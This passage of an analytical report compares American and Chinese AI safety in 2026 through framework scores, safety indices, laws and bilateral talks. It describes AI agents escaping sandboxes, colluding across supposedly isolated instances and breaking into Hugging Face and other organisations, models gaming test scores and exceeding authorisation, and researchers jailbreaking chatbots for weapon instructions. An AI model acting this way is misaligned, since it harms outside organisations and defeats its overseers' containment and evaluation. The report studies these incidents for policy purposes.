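| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
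| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver (South Korea) | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere (Canada) | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The low scores partly reflect a deliberately demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their rules. But most companies could do much better by copying what others already do. A company that matched the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18.

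Much of the weakness comes from vague wording. Companies write that they "may consider" pausing, or that they will keep risk "acceptable", without defining the word. Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would tolerate. Several measure their own risk against what competitors are doing, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could gradually lower standards across the industry.

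Most companies scored close to zero for committing to look for dangers nobody had thought of. Their plans for loss of control mostly described research they hoped to do. Independent oversight was also rare. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk.

The assessment covers what companies have written, not what they do. A careful company that writes little gets a low score, while xAI gets credit for promises whether or not it keeps them. Wording also explains some surprising rankings. Meta finished just above Google DeepMind because it was more explicit about how a disaster might happen. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, however, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its framework, from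 before the company dropped its pledge to pause.

None of the 12 companies is Chinese, because SaferAI assessed only companies that had published a framework. Z.ai had promised one in Seoul, but Alibaba and DeepSeek had not.

### American and Chinese companies compared

The Future of Life Institute grades American and Chinese companies by the same method. Its summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblower protection. Seven experts, including the Beijing AI safety researcher Yi Zeng, graded the evidence from A to F. They had a guide to Chinese regulation so that they would not mark a company down simply for working under a different system. The overall score is out of 4.3.

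| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | D |
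| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice as large as the gap between those averages, so you can infer little about how careful a developer is from the fact that it is American. Z.ai and Alibaba also score higher than Meta and xAI on current harms, a category that includes performance on standard safety tests, privacy, past incidents and military use.

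All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, where the panel looked for evidence of dangerous-capability tests and outside checks. The index relies on public documents and a voluntary survey, which Z.ai answered but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. Its evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, so the grades for OpenAI and Anthropic do not reflect what became public that summer.

Tests of models don't depend on what companies disclose. On 1 December the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that runs 17 sets of tests on American and Chinese models. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Open-weight models from China's Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but so were those from America's Nvidia. One set of tests measures how often a model exploits a loophole to get a good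 score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 per cent of cases, compared with 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7.

American companies had both the best and the worst results in hijacking tests. Gray Swan's testers took over Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3 per cent of the time, and an open-weight Nvidia model 94.3 per cent of the time. Whether a model is open-weight therefore seems to matter at least as much as where it was made. Chinese developers publish more of their best models openly, which may explain some of the difference between the two countries.

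On the same day, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. It is useful for judging misuse, but it would not have caught the most serious failures of 2026, because in those cases the models did things nobody had asked them to do.

### The break-ins of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August incident report, the company didn't establish that its own agents had probably carried out the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended.

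METR published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

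The well-known cases are probably a small part of the total. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' activity since July, and that by 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to the agents. Some of these incidents may have been trivial, but most of the organisations have not been publicly named, so outsiders can't tell how many incidents were serious.

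In these cases, the models attacked outsiders during tests of their hacking skills. A developer that ran no such tests would have avoided these accidents, and one that never checked its records wouldn't have found them. A simple count of known incidents therefore makes careful companies look worse than careless ones. It also makes Chinese companies look safer, because they have disclosed no comparable break-in but have to report serious incidents only to the authorities, not the public.

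Still, the break-ins are evidence of inadequate containment at companies near the top of both SaferAI's and the Future of Life Institute's rankings. They also involved the kinds of risk that the companies' frameworks covered least. Companies had prepared mainly for people misusing a finished model, and had committed to very little about unforeseen dangers or loss of control. In July the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before using a model widely within the company, rather than afterwards.

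It's less clear whether rivalry contributed to the mistake. Engineers can configure a test badly without cutting corners, and outsiders can't easily tell from this kind of mistake whether they were rushed.

### What made the companies pause

OpenAI announced a first pause in training on 18 August. According to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where a developer runs a system it doesn't yet trust. OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks, moved resources to safety work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

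The second pause was shorter but covered more of the company's work. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped both training its most capable models and running them internally. It then set teams of agents to attack its research environments, and the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI repaired these flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed on 1 October.

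OpenAI published its account of the changes, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, three weeks after training had restarted. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though it did not claim that escape was now impossible. The exercise was serious, since it uncovered real flaws, but OpenAI both ran it and decided when the result was good enough.

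In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 19 November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. The newer model's low rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests is encouraging, though cheating on a task is not quite the same problem as exceeding one's authority.

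Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It kept releasing models that autumn, including Fable 5.2 in November.

These pauses shortened the American lead only slightly. Even if OpenAI had stopped all its work during both pauses, it would have lost 25 days, or about 12 per cent of a seven-month lead over Chinese models. The actual loss was smaller because the first pause covered only part of its training.

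Neither The Straits Times nor The Tribune reports that OpenAI gave China as a reason for the autumn pause, for keeping it short or for ending it. Failures at OpenAI itself triggered the pause. Its leaders may have thought about China without mentioning it, but competition did not prevent them from stopping.

China features much more in proposals for a general pause. In the months before the break-ins, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option to slow down or pause, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, every such offer depended on well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that all could verify. None of the three companies promised to pause first, and their proposals did not specify what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

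The difference makes sense given who suffers if a company carries on. In the invented race, a disaster hits both countries, so a company that stops alone bears all the losses from stopping but gets only part of the benefit. After a break-in, the company that caused it faces angry victims, investigators and perhaps lawsuits. It therefore has a reason to stop regardless of what its rivals do, but only after something has gone wrong.

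### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish frameworks that also cover models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.004 per cent of the $25 billion that Scott Alexander expects a next-generation model to cost, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The law may even give companies a reason to write vaguely, because precise promises are easier to enforce.

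SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those reports are exempt from public-records requests, so the public may learn no more from them than from the reports Chinese companies make to their authorities. As passed, the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify. The law's effect will depend largely on how California implements it, and in *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's choices to affect AI governance well beyond its borders.

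New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reported that developers would have to register from November 2026. Illinois also has a law, SB 315. In July the Future of Life Institute listed both among state laws already in force or due to take effect. American developers that offer their most capable models in Europe must also comply with the EU's AI Act. They can do so by signing a code of practice that requires them to give regulators a framework.

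No federal law sets safety standards for frontier models. The strongest federal action of 2026, the June order against Anthropic, used export-control powers. But the administration has become more involved since Trump repealed Biden's reporting requirements. In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

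On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place, and an independent committee of its board should have met to review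 its compliance.

The accord calls for auditors and board committees, which are much of what SaferAI found missing from the frameworks, and for controls that address the kind of failure that occurred at Hugging Face. But the companies hire their own auditors, and they face no penalty for missing a deadline, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The first deadline hasn't passed yet, so it's too early to say whether the accord has changed anything.

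Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the administration's current practice into law.
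- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and require tests before a model was used even internally. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improved.

All three were still proposals in early December. None would override stronger state laws, although Trump had ordered the Justice Department a year earlier to challenge such laws in court. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of it would not take effect for 18 months. The longest current estimate puts Chinese models nine months behind American ones, so Chinese developers would probably match today's best American models before the new rules applied.

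## How accurate each side's picture is, and what could correct it

Developers in both countries are subject to rules and have had failures they are responsible for, so the usual one-line descriptions of either side are too simple. The five beliefs in the table come from speeches, newspapers and lobbying, which show that people express these beliefs but not how many hold them or how firmly. A survey could measure this by asking voters, AI researchers and officials in each country how careful they think the other country's developers are.

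| Belief | Judgement | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|
| China has no AI guardrails | False, though its binding rules hardly touch catastrophic risks | How strictly officials enforce the rules |
| Chinese firms do not test for catastrophic risks | False as a blanket statement, but most probably do less than the leading American firms | Tests that firms keep private |
| Chinese safety talk is only for show | False of the rules on content, partly right about some pledges | What China's leaders would give up for safety |
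| American firms are unregulated | False, though no federal law sets safety standards for frontier models | Whether firms follow their own frameworks internally |
| American safety talk is only containment | False of the companies' pauses, partly right about proposals tied to chip controls | The motives behind a proposal |

### Beliefs about China

China's registration and security assessments for public chatbots are guardrails, but the country has no binding rule that makes developers test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. An American official would be right to complain about that, though American federal law doesn't require such a test either.

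China's rules also don't guarantee that a chatbot is safe. In Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, researchers at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, describe getting DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to explain how to make fentanyl, anthrax and explosives. It took about five minutes, using a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI had since closed the loophole, and it terminated the researchers' accounts after one attempt. The researchers also tried DeepSeek on the company's own website, where any extra filters should have been working. The tests were informal and newer models have replaced the ones tested, but the results suggest that a company can satisfy Chinese regulators and still release a chatbot that is easy to misuse.

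The belief that Chinese firms don't test for catastrophic risks is harder to judge. DeepSeek has reportedly run such tests without publishing them, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of what the model could do. As Sheehan says, most Chinese developers probably do less than OpenAI or Anthropic. The counts by SemiAnalysis and Concordia AI are consistent with that, but nobody outside the companies can say how much less they do.

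Chinese interest in AI safety is growing. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke cites Concordia AI's finding that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026 (The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*). But papers are only indirect evidence of what companies do, because a scientist can publish one without any developer changing a release.

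The case that Chinese safety talk is for show rests largely on the government's goals for AI. According to Lingua Sinica, the State Council's 2017 plan listed a stronger international position as the main benefit of AI, ahead of security and economic growth. Provincial governments also have a record of ignoring safety rules when Beijing sets an ambitious target, as many did with environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s. According to the newsletter, the same pattern appears in self-driving cars. Hello, a bicycle-sharing company, planned to put 70,000 of them on the road by 2027, and one of its co-founders called safety a priority. Within months, one of its test cars ran over two pedestrians in Hunan, although China already had standards for these vehicles.

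This is good evidence that enforcement can be weak, but a government that wants prestige from AI also has a reason to avoid a humiliating accident. Much of the official guidance on loss of control is written in Chinese as instructions for Chinese companies, so it probably isn't meant to impress foreigners. The charge of trying to impress foreigners fits the Seoul pledge better, since no Chinese signatory had kept it by 2025.

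A more useful test is whether anyone has given anything up because of the talk about safety. Companies delayed chatbots for months in 2023 while regulators finished writing China's content rules. For catastrophic risks, there are few examples besides Z.ai's delay. China's leaders haven't yet had to make a visible choice between frontier safety and catching up with the United States, so it is hard to know which they would choose.

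### Beliefs about the United States

Lingua Sinica also describes the United States as having "little to no AI regulation". That was more accurate when the newsletter came out in late 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect and the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

Each side can misjudge the other by looking for its own system there. A Chinese official who looked for an American equivalent of China's pre-launch assessment would still find none in federal law, and might conclude that nothing restrains American companies. An American who looked for published tests of Chinese models might conclude that nobody runs any.

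Chinese suspicion that AI safety is a pretext for containing China was prominent before the autumn talks. According to The Korea Times, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that the talks could become another attempt to hold back Chinese technology. In July, President Xi said that AI must always be under human control, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

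The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence against this belief, because they delayed the two companies and did not slow China. But the suspicion is reasonable when the same person asks for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls, as Amodei did. The US Commerce Department gave it more support on 16 November 2026 by restricting China's remote access to advanced chips three days before Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI.

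Someone can sincerely fear losing control of AI and also want China to stay behind. Chinese officials can't observe which motive is stronger, but they can check whether a proposal's terms would bind American developers as tightly as Chinese ones.

### Why mistakes last

One source of confusion is that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The phrase usually translated as "AI safety" can refer to keeping a system under human control, protecting it from hackers, or preventing it from producing content that threatens the Communist Party.

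Analysts interpret the companies' December 2024 pledge very differently. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw it as evidence of a surprising consensus between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards against catastrophe. China Media Project points out that ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the national standards for testing chatbots, which put political content first. It infers that the companies probably understood *anquan* in much the same way when they signed. The text doesn't settle which interpretation is right, because a company could fulfill its promise to red-team its models by asking them about Taiwan, nerve agents, or both.

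Rules on content are also easy to mistake for rules on catastrophic risk. The testing standard asks each provider to prepare at least 2,000 questions and update them at least once a month. China Media Project looked at sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard, and found that advocacy of human rights was classed as a possible threat to state power. When its researchers asked models from Z.ai and DeepSeek to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, neither model named one. An American who had heard only how many questions the standard requires and how often they are updated might think China tests its models for dangerous abilities more thoroughly than the United States does.

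People who learn this can make the opposite mistake and dismiss everything China publishes on AI safety as censorship. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". China Media Project criticized this as an overstatement in 2025, before TC260 published the two versions of its framework that cover loss of control most fully. Clark's view has more support now, at least as a description of what Chinese officials write.

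Silence misleads in a different way, because how much it reveals depends on how often companies that test publish their results. Suppose an American analyst thinks it equally likely that a Chinese company does or doesn't test its models for help with biological weapons, then finds that it has published nothing. The chance that it tests falls from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent if nine in ten companies that test also publish, but only to about 44 per cent if one in five does. An analyst who is used to American companies that publish a lot may therefore be far too confident that a silent Chinese company doesn't test.

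Chinese readers can make the reverse mistake about American accidents, for example by reading too much into how fully companies and investigators reported the Hugging Face break-in.

Some speakers also gain when others are mistaken. An American company that wants fewer rules has little reason to publicise China's rules, and a Chinese newspaper that wants to discredit chip controls has little reason to draw attention to OpenAI's pauses.

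Advocates of cooperation have interests too. Lingua Sinica accuses Concordia AI of amplifying Chinese promises. Concordia AI does highlight progress, and in October 2026 its newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered a new safety department at ByteDance. But its count of which Chinese developers publish safety results did not make them look good.

### Safety in parallel

In July 2026 Sheehan proposed an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would take precautions because its own security required them, whatever the other did. Their talks would aim to help both build safer systems and to let each see what precautions the other was taking, but not to reach a binding agreement.

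For the first purpose, the two sides would share warnings about new threats and ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading a human operator. Sharing tests is delicate because working out how to test for an ability can be close to working out how to build it. Sheehan gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, which he considers worth giving even to an adversary. Where details are too risky to share, officials could discuss their general approach to testing.

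He thinks each country can learn from the other. The United States has been researching frontier safety for longer, while China has spent four years running a system of registration, tests and technical standards without dramatically slowing innovation. He doesn't want the United States to copy that system, much of which conflicts with American ideas about free speech and the state's power over companies, but he thinks some of its mechanisms are worth studying.

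The second purpose doesn't require either side to trust the other. If a Chinese official says his government takes a danger seriously, the Americans can't simply believe him. But Sheehan argues that over the course of a dialogue, each side can often tell whether the other has thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards. American officials could combine that impression with what they know of China's interests to predict what it might do.

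A better test can be useful to a country whatever its rival is doing, but learning about the rival's precautions changes a country's conduct only if reassurance would make it more careful, as in an assurance game. If both countries were already taking every worthwhile precaution regardless of the other, as Sheehan hopes they will, reassurance would change little.

Some official commentary in China makes a similar case for visibility. On 1 October, the state-run site China Economic Net wrote that the two countries could reduce misjudgements by sharing experience and assessing risks together. It also criticised barriers to trade and technology, an issue Sheehan wants to keep out of the talks. He thinks the United States should walk away if China offers safety measures only in exchange for looser chip controls, because he doubts that a government would do the difficult technical work well if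 it had agreed to it half-heartedly, as a concession.

### If the news is bad, or staged

A sceptic can reply that accurate information could make both countries less safe if it shows that a rival is careless. In the invented race, A cuts corners only if it thinks B is more than 63 per cent likely to do so. Suppose A puts the chance at 50 per cent and is therefore careful. If an inspection then proves that B is cutting corners, A does better by cutting them too, and the chance of disaster rises from 30 to 45 per cent.

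If A had started at 70 per cent, it would already have been neglecting safety. Bad news would then have changed nothing, and good news would have made A careful. In this example, information can make A more careful only if A is already suspicious enough to be careless, and less careful only if A still trusts B enough to be careful.

The case for showing each side how the other handles AI safety is strongest where suspicion is already high. If Sheehan is right that leaders without information assume the worst, the truth could hardly make them more suspicious. Amodei, by contrast, already wants a slowdown and bases its length on China's speed. Proof that Chinese laboratories were careless might make him, or officials who agree with him, less willing to slow down.

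A full inspection would probably give each side reasons for both reassurance and worry. American visitors might find more private testing in China than the public record shows, but less than at the leading American companies. Chinese visitors would find extensive tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, but would also learn why those companies' agents had been able to escape.

The other objection is that a government could stage what it shows. It could choose which laboratory foreigners visit and which results they see, and its experts could talk fluently about precautions that nobody takes. Sheehan's test would catch officials who hadn't thought about a danger, but officials can understand a danger without guarding against it. OpenAI's staff understood why agents need containment, and the agents broke into Hugging Face anyway. During the Cold War, Soviet officials knew what the Biological Weapons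 Convention prohibited, and the Soviet Union violated it anyway.

It is harder for a developer to stage tests that the other country runs itself. American officials can download China's open-weight models and examine them, as CAISI has done. Chinese officials can't download Astra or Mythos, so they depend more on what OpenAI and Anthropic publish. American officials can therefore learn how Chinese models behave more easily than how their developers test them, while the reverse is true for Chinese officials studying American models. An exchange could start with how Chinese developers test their models and how American models behave.

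### The dialogue since May 2026

The 2024 Geneva talks had no follow-up for two years. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new dialogue.

The US-China dialogue on AI held its first session in the United States in September, as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Sheehan and Thorbecke recommend keeping such talks separate from trade negotiations, but Bessent and He also negotiate over tariffs, and Beijing badly wants relief from chip controls. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls".

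When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the American one uses "SI", for super intelligence, wherever the Chinese one uses "AI". Trump uses "SI" to mean AI in general, but anyone who took it literally might think the American channel covered only systems far more capable than today's. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new wording, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but the Chinese text doesn't use it.

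On 28 September, China's Foreign Ministry welcomed further exchanges with the United States but repeated that it preferred the United Nations as the main channel for international talks (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

The incident channel still needs a lot of work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told the US government broadcaster VOA that each government must first require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two sides must then agree on which incidents are serious enough to share, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Both countries already require some reporting, but neither designed its requirements for sharing reports with a foreign government.

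What would count as an incident isn't settled. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to a website in either country should trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that standard, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify. A low threshold would reveal more about how each country's laboratories operate, but it would overload officials with minor cases and force companies to disclose more.

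The channel would be most useful in the kind of crisis Xiao describes, in which an accident looks like an attack. It might do less to correct beliefs about carelessness, because the country that reported more accidents would look worse.

Bessent's speech in New York on 10 November addressed that problem more directly. He said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that one of its purposes was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He added that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The speech came close to Sheehan's proposal and was a marked change from Bessent's earlier warning against letting any other country set the global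 standard.

Less than two weeks before he met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told CBS that China had no AI guardrails. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, as HuffPost Greece reports.

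Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military action on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That would go further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limit on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, and the agreement covers how armies use AI without addressing how laboratories test it.

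The rivalry was just as visible that week. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence (SI). Back in Washington, he said that the two countries could create safeguards together, but also that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted there, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

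Experts disagree about whether the American lead helps or hinders the talks. Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more freedom to approve them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He suspects September's modest results may be near the limit of what the relationship allows. Both could be right, since a country that feels safely ahead may be willing to talk while a country that is behind but sees a chance of winning is reluctant to accept limits.

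No public account of the Shenzhen meeting describes an exchange of testing practices. United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it did or what it produced. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese business publication Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could list its requirements in writing without revealing how any model works, though both would have few to list on catastrophic risks.
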